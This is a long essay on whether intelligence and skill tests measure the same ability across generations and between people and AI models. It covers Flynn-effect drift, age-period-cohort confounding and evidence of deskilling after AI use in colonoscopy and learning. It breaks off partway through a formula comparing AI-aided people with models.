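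Those two questions show differential item functioning (DIF), which means a question is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. Researchers look for it by matching people from the two years on ability, often using their scores on the remaining questions, and comparing how many in each matched group answer the suspect question correctly.

Someone who doesn't know what a telegram is does have a gap in their knowledge, and the lower score correctly shows that people in 2020 know less about the world of 2000. But they also know things that nobody could have asked about in 2000. An old test doesn't measure that knowledge, so the lower score doesn't show that they know less overall.

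### Drift in Dutch and French tests

Drift can affect rising scores as well as falling ones. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five tests on which later groups had done better. They used new Dutch data from the adult Wechsler test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's intelligence test (1982 to 1993), and reanalysed two data sets from other researchers. They concluded that measurement invariance across cohorts was "untenable". Some subtests had uniform bias, meaning that people in one cohort scored higher than equally able people in the other, by the same amount at every level of ability. Ability may still have risen, but the gain in scores doesn't measure by how much.

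In France, drift made it look as if intelligence had declined when it probably hadn't. In 2015 Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn reported that French people had lost 3.8 IQ points between 1999 and 2009, and argued that the cause was biological. They had compared a recent sample's WAIS-III scores with the test's 1999 French norms. *No negative Flynn effect in France* (Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon, 2021) reanalysed the data and found a significant decline only on subtests that mainly measure cultural knowledge. A second dataset gave the same result, with steady performance on the other subtests.

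They then looked for DIF in the five subtests that had declined. About a quarter of the questions were significantly harder for the recent sample than for equally able people in the original sample. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of 0.95. A biological decline would be unlikely to affect general knowledge without also affecting reasoning with unfamiliar shapes.

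Norms from a lower-scoring generation inflate IQ scores, but outdated questions can lower them. A court that subtracts points for old norms may therefore overcorrect if outdated questions have already lowered the score.

A later study, *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time*, compared questions that appeared in the same or nearly the same form in more than one of the French editions of 1989, 1999 and 2009. More than half had changed in statistical properties such as difficulty. Most of the changes were small, but they tended to go in the same direction within a subtest. Verbal subtests generally became harder, while two nonverbal ones, Block Design (copying patterns with blocks) and Matrix Reasoning (completing patterns of shapes), became easier. Correcting for this drift revealed an overall rise in performance between 1989 and 2009, at least on these questions.

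Publishers choose the shared questions, and they have good reason to drop any that have aged badly. The full tests may therefore have drifted more than the shared questions did.

The same problem could affect the apparent slowdown on the WAIS-5, which is inferred from a small gap between the same people's scores on the WAIS-5 and the WAIS-IV. If some WAIS-IV questions had become dated by 2023, people would have done worse on them, making the gap too small. Testing the same people on both editions removes differences between people, but it doesn't correct for dated questions.

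### Three separate trends in Norway

One way to avoid differences between editions is to keep using the same test. The Norwegian Armed Forces have given the same one every year since 1954, and for decades nearly every young man in the country took it. It consists of figure matrices (completing a pattern of shapes), word similarities (identifying synonyms) and mathematical reasoning. Average scores rose until 1993 and then fell, which researchers often cite as evidence that the Flynn effect gave way to a reverse Flynn effect, a fall in average test performance.

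In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that different parts of the test accounted for the rise and the fall in scores. No single ability rose and fell as the average score did. The gains up to 1993 came mostly from figure matrices. The later decline came mainly from word similarities and mathematics, while matrices scores held steady. Mathematics scores are now below their 1957 level.

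The researchers used two statistical models to test whether a change in general mental ability could explain these trends. One, multiple-group factor analysis, fits the equation x = τ + λθ + ε to each cohort and checks which of its terms stay the same. The other treats the year of testing as a possible influence on general ability and on each subtest separately:

θ = γ × year + ζ

x = τ + λθ + β × year + ε

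In these equations, γ is the yearly change in general ability, ζ is the variation between people tested in the same year, and β is any further change that affects only one subtest. If changes in general ability explained the rise and fall in scores, β would be close to zero for all three subtests. Nordmo and colleagues instead traced both the rise and the fall to specific subtests. The blogger Cremieux writes in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, a commentary on the paper, that the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers required equal intercepts across cohorts.

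A change in scores on one subtest can reflect a change in people, in the questions or in both. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* suggests that the vocabulary scores fell because words chosen in the 1950s had become antiquated, which is a problem with the questions. It also suggests that the mathematics scores fell because Norwegian schools had moved from hand calculation towards concepts, which would mean that people had lost a specific skill, though not necessarily their general ability to reason. β combines both kinds of change, so an analyst needs other evidence to separate them, such as whether the same people do well on a newly written vocabulary test.

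Both explanations are compatible with *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), a study of the same conscript data, because language and schooling are part of the environment.

Cremieux goes further and concludes that the intelligence of the population has barely changed beyond what demographic shifts would predict. The three Norwegian subtests can't establish that, because three changes in average scores aren't enough to determine four unknowns: the change in general ability and a separate change in the difficulty of each subtest. Suppose all the loadings are 0.7 and scores rise by 0.7 SD on matrices, 0.2 on words and not at all on mathematics. If the difficulty of the mathematics subtest hasn't changed, general ability hasn't either, and the matrices have become easier. If the difficulty of the matrices hasn't changed, general ability has risen by a full SD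 and the other two subtests have become much harder. Both accounts fit the averages perfectly. The Norwegian data are strong evidence against a general rise and fall that moved all three subtests together, but they leave the size of any change in general ability uncertain.

### Mixed trends in the United States

*Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) used answers from 394,378 American adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018, which included questions from an open-source intelligence test. The researchers compared people of the same age across years, such as 18-year-olds in 2006 and in 2007. The table gives the average trend for people aged 18 to 60, with the yearly changes also converted into IQ points per decade.

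| Part of the test | Questions | Period | SD a year | IQ points a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | 11 | 2006–2018 | −0.009 | −1.4 |
| Letter and number series | 8 | 2006–2018 | −0.012 | −1.8 |
| Verbal reasoning | 16 | 2006–2018 | +0.002 | +0.3 |
| Three-dimensional rotation | 24 | 2011–2018 | +0.030 | +4.5 |
| Overall score, without rotation | 35 | 2006–2018 | −0.013 | −2.0 |
| Overall score, with rotation | 60 | 2011–2018 | −0.009 | −1.4 |

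People became better at recognising rotated shapes but slightly worse at completing patterns, so the overall score reflects neither trend. In Norway, by contrast, matrix scores held steady and verbal scores fell.

The overall score in the last row of the table fell by almost 0.01 SD a year, although the trends in the individual tests, weighted by number of questions, suggest it should have risen by about that much. Rotation, which accounts for 24 of the 60 questions, improved quickly, and the nine-question version of the series test was flat over the same years. The estimate is rough because the matrix and verbal trends cover a longer period. The scoring may explain the difference. Each participant answered only a sample of the questions, and the overall score was the share they got right. Rotation was the hardest part of the test, so if later participants received more rotation questions,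 their overall scores would have fallen even if their ability hadn't.

The participants may have changed too. They chose to take the survey, and Dworak and colleagues think that many early participants found it through teachers, conferences or academic websites, while later ones more often found it through social media or news articles. Later participants also had more education. Adjusting for education and gender increased the overall fall from 2011 to 2018 from 0.009 to 0.034 SD a year. Among 18-year-olds it reached 0.062 SD a year, or about nine IQ points a decade, three times as fast as the rise Flynn found. A fall that fast is at least as likely to come from a change in who took the survey as from a decline in young Americans' reasoning.

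Falling motivation could explain some of the decline, since people who come for a personality test may not try hard on puzzles. But as Dworak and colleagues point out, it wouldn't explain why scores rose on the hardest puzzles. Their analysis tracks average scores over time, so it can't show whether individual questions kept the same difficulty.

### A decline in Germany that passed the test

The best evidence for a real decline comes from German schools. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared representative samples of 15-year-olds from 2012, 2018 and 2022, a total of 19,474 pupils. The pupils had 14 minutes to answer 16 questions, choosing two figures to complete a sequence in each.

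Scores fell by 0.38 SD over the ten years. When the researchers fitted a model that held the questions' properties constant across years, the estimated fall in ability was 0.34 SD, or about 5.1 IQ points. (The published rates, 4.68 to 5.17 points a decade, are slightly lower than these figures imply because they count 2012 to 2022 as eleven years.) The model passed even the strictest invariance check. Its comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, dropped from 0.968 to 0.964, and a drop of up to 0.01 is usually accepted.

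Oberleiter and colleagues therefore interpret the decline as a real change in ability and not an effect of, for instance, the way pupils took the test. The second claim is less certain, because pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on a computer in 2018 and 2022, and nearly three-quarters of the decline came between 2012 and 2018. An invariance test can detect whether using a screen makes some questions harder than others. But if using a screen makes all the questions harder to a similar degree, the difference will appear in the model as a fall in ability.

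The comparison between 2018 and 2022 avoids this problem because both groups used computers. Model-adjusted scores fell by 0.09 SD, or about 1.4 IQ points, between those years. There is therefore good evidence of a decline after 2018, but it is much smaller than the headline figure. To measure the change before 2018 properly, researchers would have needed to give some pupils the paper version and others the computer version in the same year.

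Other abilities in German-speaking countries haven't followed the same trend. Oberleiter and colleagues summarise work by Lazaridis and colleagues (2022), who found gains in verbal knowledge and learning efficiency, losses in spatial orientation and working memory, and no change in processing speed. The spatial losses contrast with the American gains in mental rotation, and the verbal gains with the Norwegian losses in vocabulary. One possible explanation is that people are specialising more, so that skill at one kind of task predicts skill at others less well than it used to. A single average would then describe each new generation less well.

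### Do people and AI models take the same test?

All these comparisons are between people, who at least have similar brains and childhoods, but even people may reach their answers in different ways. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, propose that people born more recently approach analogies differently and can match items by the role each one plays in a pattern, even when nothing about its appearance suggests that role. For example, when a circle in one row corresponds to a square in the next, someone trying to match circles with circles gets stuck, but someone looking for "the shape that changes" can still match the two. On this theory, part of the rise in scores on pattern tests comes from a different way of reading the questions.

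An AI model may differ from people much more. In the equation for a test score, the model can have its own τ and λ on every question, and its θ may be a different ability. A person who can answer hard algebra questions can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, because people usually learn arithmetic first, but a model that answers the same algebra questions may still fail at arithmetic.

This makes "human level" depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has ten questions that people find easy and ten that they find hard. The average person answers nine of the easy ones and five of the hard ones correctly, while a model answers six and eight. Both score 14. The publisher then replaces five easy questions with hard ones. If both still answer the same share of each type correctly, the average person now scores 12 and the model 15, so the model leads only because the test changed.

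An unchanged test can produce the same result. In the general knowledge example, a model that scored 7 out of 10 in 2000 would have matched the average person. With the same score in 2020, it would be 0.68 points ahead, even though neither the model nor the test had changed. The questions about telegrams and carbon paper would account for 0.60 of that lead. A language model trained on decades of old text may have no trouble with words that young people no longer use.

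Questions can also become easier for models alone. If a benchmark's questions and answers appear in a model's training data, the model can score higher on them without being any better at similar questions it hasn't seen. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF), here in the model's favour. A model's score can also change when only the software around it changes, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

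### What it would take to check

Testing invariance between people and models is harder than testing it between two generations of people, because factor analysis needs many test-takers in each group and one model is a single test-taker. Running that model a hundred times measures its consistency but doesn't show how abilities vary together across models. Researchers could test a hundred different models, but many would share training data or descend from the same earlier model, so they wouldn't be a hundred independent cases.

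A simpler check is to compare success rates question by question. If a model has the same total score as a group of people but succeeds on different questions, the model and the people differ in what they can do, and the total doesn't show it. In Ying and colleagues' terms, such a model is human-level but not human-like.

Few human baselines contain enough answers per question to show whether the same questions are difficult for people and models, though a baseline far too small for this can still give a useful average. SimpleBench's baseline has roughly one answer per question, and Mercor's has 12 accountants on four tasks. The human data that ARC Prize released for ARC-AGI-3 average about 14 attempts per environment, so the success rate in a typical environment has a margin of error of around 26 percentage points either way. A study needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance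 of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% on a single question.

### When a different route doesn't matter

A company that needs correct accounts has little reason to care whether its software reasons like an accountant. If an AI and a professional do the same representative work under the same conditions, and judges apply the same standard to the results, comparing the results is meaningful without measurement invariance, because the comparison is about the work itself and not an ability inferred from it.

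This reply is right about claims that concern only test scores, but many claims about AI concern abilities. Burnell and colleagues, for example, want to rank models against adults on abilities such as memory and reasoning. To say that a model reasons better than 80% of adults, and not just that it solved more of these particular puzzles than they did, we need evidence that the test measures the same ability in both.

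Employers can also mistake one kind of claim for the other. When an accountant passes a professional exam, an employer can reasonably assume they have skills the exam never tested, such as noticing that a client has sent the wrong file, because people who pass usually do. A model's pass doesn't support the same assumption. Claude Opus 5's perfect score on Mercor's simplified tasks, for instance, doesn't guarantee that it can do the full job. To find out whether a model can close the books, an employer has to test it on that task.

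## Which generation should be the comparison group, and is AI changing it?

Even if a test measures the same ability every year, an evaluator has to decide whose ability to compare the AI with. Accountants who qualified in the 1990s and accountants who have used AI since university may get different scores on the same bookkeeping tasks, so a model could score above one group and below the other. The difference between the groups could come from age, training or conditions in the year of the test.

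### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect is a change that comes with growing older. A period effect is a change over calendar time that affects people of all ages. A cohort effect is a difference between people that comes from when they were born or trained. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* gives examples from health: hearts weaken with age, a war or famine raises death rates while it lasts, and shared experiences before birth or in early life can set a generation apart.

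The three are hard to separate because any two of the dates determine the third:

birth year = test year − age

Suppose scores change by a points for each year of age, p points for each calendar year and c points for each later year of birth. Apart from a constant, the average score is:

score = a × age + p × test year + c × birth year

Replacing birth year with test year minus age gives:

score = (a − c) × age + (p + c) × test year

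However many people researchers test, they can estimate only the two combinations in brackets. For example, suppose 30-year-olds outscore 60-year-olds by 9 points in this year's test, or 0.3 points for each year of age. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | a | p | c | Per year of age, in one test year (a − c) | Per test year, at the same age (p + c) | Per year, for the same people (a + p) |
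|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability declines with age | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Each generation starts higher | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Ability declines with age, but conditions improve for everyone | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

A second round of testing ten years later would distinguish the first explanation from the other two. But no amount of testing can separate the second from the third, because they predict the same score for every age in every year. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general rule that adding the same number to the age and cohort slopes and subtracting it from the period slope leaves the fit equally good. Researchers can choose between such explanations only with an assumption or with evidence from outside the scores.

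The problem affects only straight-line trends. If unaided scores had been flat for years and then began to fall at every age in 2023, researchers could identify the bend as a period effect. They would still have to work out whether AI, the aftermath of the pandemic or something else caused it.

### How differences between generations passed for ageing

Early intelligence testers compared people of different ages in a single year and treated the differences as changes that occur as a person ages. *What Can We Learn From Longitudinal Studies of Adult Development?* (Schaie, 2005) traces the history. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first IQ test for American use in 1916, assumed that intelligence peaked at 16 and then stayed level. Tests of American soldiers in the First World War suggested the peak might come as early as 13. In 1933 Jones and Conrad published results for most residents aged 10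 to 60 in a New England community, and found large age differences on some subtests but not on others. Such studies encouraged the belief that most abilities decline from early adulthood.

By the 1950s, other researchers had begun to retest adults they had first tested as children or young adults, and found that most abilities held up at least into middle age. K. Warner Schaie had found the usual age differences in 1956, when he tested a random sample of members of a health plan in the Seattle area. In 1963 he turned this survey into the Seattle Longitudinal Study by retesting as many of the original participants as he could find and testing a new random sample from the same health plan. The new comparison between age groups looked like the old one, but the people he retested peaked at different ages and declined at different rates than either comparison implied.

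Schaie delayed publication until he had a model that could explain the discrepancy, and a third round in 1970 gave similar results. He concluded that the generations differed substantially. A comparison between age groups can show how individuals change, but only if the environment is perfectly stable and the generations don't differ. In a society that changes quickly, some older people "have not declined but appear obsolete", because they learned skills that have since gone out of use.

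Retesting has its own bias, the practice effect. To avoid it, Salthouse (2014), in *Aging Cognition Unconfounded by Prior Test Experience*, compared people born in the same years who took their first test in different years, such as 25-year-olds in 1984 and 32-year-olds in 1991. He used data from Seattle, Sweden and his own project in Virginia. Scores on most abilities other than vocabulary generally fell with age, at rates close to those found in ordinary comparisons between age groups. Salthouse concludes that practice can hide decline in people who take a test repeatedly.

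A generation's first-time scores change by a + p points a year, while the gap between age groups in one year is a − c. His finding that the two match implies that p + c is close to zero, which means that people of a given age score about the same in every test year. That may have been true of the period he studied, which began in the 1980s. The Flynn effect made it false for much of the twentieth century, so Schaie's explanation still holds for the early studies.

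Salthouse's Virginia analysis is also less independent than it looks. To account for differences in who volunteered each year, he adjusted for participants' scores on four tests with fixed age norms. If the whole population had improved, this adjustment would have removed some of the improvement as if it were a difference between volunteers.

A more recent comparison uses PIAAC, a survey of adult skills by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne et al., 2025) shows that among 147,667 people in 25 countries, average literacy and numeracy are lower in each successive age group from about 30 onward. But Germany retested 3,263 of its participants after 3.5 years, and their results imply that literacy rises until age 46 and numeracy until 41. The researchers corrected for reversion to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually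 low or high scores to score closer to the average next time. This correction wouldn't remove any gains from having taken the test before, so the true peaks may come earlier.

Practice is less likely to explain a second finding. Among employed people, those who used their reading or mathematics skills more than the median showed no decline up to 65, the oldest age in the study. Those who used them less began to decline in their mid-thirties. Regular use may preserve a skill, although people whose skills are slipping may also avoid tasks that need them. If disuse causes the decline, AI tools that take over reading and calculation could make it start earlier. The German data can't show whether this happens, because the survey took place years before chatbots became common.

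The age of the participants is therefore part of the baseline. IQ tests use separate norms for different age groups, but the norm sample that Burnell and colleagues propose for AI would represent adults as a whole. Its average score could change as a country's population aged, even if people at each age performed as before.

### What Norwegian brothers reveal about falling scores

Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* gives Norwegian conscripts' average scores as 99.5 for men born in 1962, 102.3 for those born in 1975, and 99.7 for those born in 1991. Ageing can't explain the rise and fall, because the army tests men at about the same age. Some researchers had blamed the fall on immigration, or on less able parents having more children and passing on their genes.

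Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested these explanations by comparing brothers. In simplified form, their method treats a man's score as:

score = family average + birth-order effect + yearly trend × birth year + chance

Subtracting one brother's score from the other's removes everything the brothers share, including the family average. The equation still needs a birth-order term because younger brothers usually score slightly lower in any period. If the decline came only from a change in which families had children, brothers born a few years apart would show no yearly trend beyond this usual gap.

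The trends within families matched those across families. Among men born before 1975, scores rose by 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them. Among those born later, scores fell by 0.33 points a year within families and 0.34 across them. A man born in 1984 would therefore score about 1.3 points lower than a brother born in 1980, in addition to the usual birth-order gap.

The close match between the trends within and across families depends on several adjustments. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains that a simpler analysis also found a rise and then a fall within families, but the fall was much smaller than across families. The final analysis used families whose first two children were boys, and adjusted for changes in the birth-order effect, reversion to the mean and missing scores. Towards the end of the period more men had no score, and these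 men tended to have low-scoring brothers. The raw average fell by only 2.6 points between the 1975 and 1991 cohorts, whereas a fall of 0.33 points a year totals about 5.3. A human baseline for AI could hide a decline in the same way if the people who would score lowest stopped volunteering.

Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so being born later doesn't give a brother worse genes. The results rule out any large role for genetic change, as well as causes that differ between families but stay the same within them, such as parents' education and family size. A change in the share of immigrants can't be responsible either, because the study included only men born in Norway to two Norwegian-born parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found no sign that less able people were having more children, and among men, the more able had more.

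Several causes remain possible because they can affect a younger brother more than an older one. According to Reason, the researchers list changes in schooling, media use, nutrition and health, and indirect effects of immigration on society. The ageing of the test could also contribute, because a younger brother is less likely to know a word that was already going out of use when the older one took the test. A decline within families therefore doesn't prove that ability fell. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* identifies the cause as environmental, but it can't separate a cohort effect from a period effect, because men tested at the same age but born later were also tested later.

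Scores have also fallen in other countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and began to fall in the early 2000s, while Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. Together with the decline among German 15-year-olds between 2018 and 2022, these results suggest that a baseline for the general population can drift by several IQ points within a generation. They don't support a single correction, because the drift's size and direction vary by country and ability.

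A profession's baseline can drift faster than a population's because its membership changes faster. If strong mathematics students stopped choosing accountancy, the average accountant would get worse even if training stayed the same. The brothers method suggests checking for this by comparing accountants from different years who had similar school grades.

### Do endoscopists get worse after using AI?

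The Nordic review also mentions a Norwegian study that attributes part of the fall in arithmetic scores to reliance on digital tools for calculation. AI could have a similar effect on a much wider range of skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

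*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

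They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69).

The later group of patients had a median age of 59 rather than 62, which would lower the detection rate, but it also included more men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but they couldn't fully adjust for the reason for each examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so other changes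 that winter could have contributed to the fall.

A weaker objection comes from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's other results, because neither adenomas nor advanced adenomas per examination fell significantly. But adenomas per examination did fall by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. The fall missed statistical significance because the counts vary so much between patients. The average number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06, but its confidence interval extends about 0.03 either way, so the study could easily have missed a 20% fall.

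A newer and larger study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

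| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than before (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). But three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The whole group also gained more than a year of ordinary experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

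For the experienced doctors, who are more like those in Poland, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but its own interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so a true odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both studies. That would mean a fall from roughly 28% to 24%.

The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the software, since it didn't improve their results even while it was on. In that case the trial provides little evidence about doctors who do rely on it.

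Other research points towards no loss or even a gain. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline after the software's introduction, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. But they note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with the software did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting any harm to doctors' performance is. On the evidence from colonoscopy, a large, permanent loss among experienced doctors looks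 unlikely, but a small or temporary one is still plausible.

### What people learn when AI helps them

Experiments with learners can assign AI at random, which makes cause and effect clearer, but most of them are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. A random 191 of them could ask GPT-5 for help on the first 12, including for the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. The AI group did worse on these than the group that had worked alone throughout, and was less persistent.

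Because the researchers assigned AI at random, a prior difference in ability between the groups is unlikely to explain this. Lost skill could explain it, but the AI group had also missed the practice that the other group got from solving 12 problems, and may have been annoyed to lose the AI. The last three problems came immediately after the first 12, so it's unclear whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

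Similar results come from programming. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI, and that group showed less mastery of the library afterwards. The results also suggested that how programmers used AI affected how much they learned.

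In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so they might have been slower anyway. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for initial ability. They also randomly varied the cost of asking AI for help, which permits a fairer test. If people assigned a low cost used more AI and later did worse alone, weaker ability couldn't explain it.

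The longest study of learners covers 26,811 secondary-school students in China over 30 months (Strömberg and colleagues, 2026, a working paper described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*). After students started using AI, their homework scores rose, but their scores on closed-book exams fell, and in the longer term they did worse on entrance exams. Researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so students who took it up may have been changing in other ways. However, a general loss of interest in school would probably have lowered homework scores as well as exam scores.

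Using AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites work by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people while they had it and neither improved nor damaged their later performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some participants received feedback designed to make them think about when to rely on the AI. On a later unaided test, they scored close to people who had never had AI. The feedback seems to have prevented most of the harm, but it didn't make them better than people who had worked alone.

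These experiments mostly show people failing to learn a skill, whereas the Polish study suggests that experts may lose one they already have. If experts lose skills, the unaided human baseline can fall within months across a whole profession, which is a period effect. If only beginners are affected, the baseline falls slowly as people who trained with AI replace those who trained without it. This is a cohort effect, and retesting today's experts would not reveal it.

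### How to detect a change in unaided skill

Di Santi and Florida propose a simple measure. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, recommend regular "AI-off" tests, in which people who normally use AI work without it. The rate of drift between two such tests is:

drift = (unaided score at t₂ − unaided score at t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

A negative result means that unaided performance is falling. The researchers have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, and it needs to be interpreted with care. In the Polish figures, a fall of 6 points in about three months is a drift of −2 points a month, and if that continued, the doctors would find no adenomas at all within a year. Two tests can show that performance has changed, but not whether the change will continue, and the formula doesn't identify the cause.

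Retesting the same people makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose accountants' average score falls from 37% to 30%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A researcher using two separate samples would need about 200 accountants in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. About 40 would be enough if the researcher tested the same people twice and their two scores had a correlation of 0.8. But practice could raise the second scores and hide the fall. Schaie addressed this problem by adding new participants in each round. In a study of accountants, comparing new participants with returning ones would show how much practice had helped, and the new participants would also bring in recently trained accountants.

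To find out whether AI caused a fall, researchers need a comparison group that didn't use it. They can then subtract the change in that group from the change among AI users:

effect of AI = (change among AI users) − (change among non-users)

With the same assumptions as before, detecting a 7-point effect would take about 80 people in each group. Random assignment is easy for an hour but difficult for a year, because few professionals will give up useful tools for that long, and some people in the comparison group may use AI anyway. A hospital network could instead introduce a tool at different sites in a random order. Sites still waiting would provide the comparison, and every site would eventually get the tool. The Polish centres randomised the days on which they used AI, which measures how much the software helps on a given day. They didn't randomise when each centre got the software, so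 they couldn't isolate the effect of having worked with it.

The timing of AI-off tests also affects what they measure. A surprise test shows how people would cope if the system failed, but the results may also reflect irritation or unfamiliarity with working alone. A scheduled test shows what people can still do after they have had time to refresh their skills. Both are useful, but a researcher who compares a scheduled test in one year with a surprise test in another could mistake the change in method for a loss of skill. Repeating the test a few weeks after people stop using AI would help show whether a loss is temporary.

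### When the baseline falls but the AI stays the same

An AI's lead over people depends on two scores:

change in lead = change in AI score − change in human score

Suppose an automatic system could find adenomas in 25% of patients like those in the Polish study. Without improving, it would have gone from trailing the doctors' 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to beating their 22.4% a few months later. A criterion-referenced claim would not have changed. For example, Zhou notes that American endoscopists have a target of 35%, which the system would have missed both times.

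The same shift could distort trials of AI assistance. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, a benefit of 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of this benefit could arise because the unaided doctors had become worse at the task. If they had all lost 6 points through earlier use of AI, the benefit over doctors who had never used it would be only 2 points. Zhou considers this explanation hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used the software before. The calculation is a worst case, but it shows why a human baseline should record participants' previous use of AI as well as the tools they had during the test.

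The right generation to compare an AI with depends on what the claim is for. A hospital choosing between a system and its current staff needs to know how those staff perform now, even if AI has weakened their skills. A researcher who wants to know whether AI has improved since 2021 needs a baseline that hasn't fallen in the meantime, such as the scores of doctors tested before they used AI. If the researcher used today's doctors instead, any harm AI had done to their skills would look like progress in AI.

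Evaluators can test current professionals at any time, but they have limited time to test people who trained without AI. Mercor's accountants had about five and a half years' experience on average when they took part in 2026, so most probably qualified before AI could do much of their work. In ten years, accountants with the same experience will have trained with AI from the start. If evaluators haven't tested enough accountants who trained without AI by then, they will have to rely on older ones, whose scores will also reflect ten more years of age and experience.

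## Should the people in the comparison group be allowed to use AI?

Many professionals now use AI every day. An evaluator who takes it away tests them under unfamiliar conditions, and one who leaves it in place partly tests the AI. Suppose Mercor tests accountants again in 2031. It could forbid AI, as it did in 2026, or let them use only the tools of a named date, or let them use whatever they have at work by then. The results would answer different questions:

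| What the accountants may use | What the comparison shows | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Whether the model can do more than people can by themselves | Researchers tracking AI over decades; firms planning for an outage |
| Tools frozen at a named date, such as August 2026 | Whether the model beats a professional equipped as people were then | Researchers measuring recent progress; safety teams with a fixed limit |
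| Today's tools | Whether a person still improves on what the model does alone | Employers deciding whether to keep a person involved |

A model could beat unaided accountants easily and still lose to accountants with current tools. Someone who reads only that it is "above human level" can't tell which comparison the evaluator made.

### Why the comparison with today's tools shrinks

If people may use the same model they are competing with, the gap between the two scores depends only on how they change its answers. Suppose the model answers a share m of the questions correctly. A person checks its work, corrects a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. The person's score is then:

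aided score = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)r

The person's lead over the model is:

aided score − m = (1 − m)r − ms

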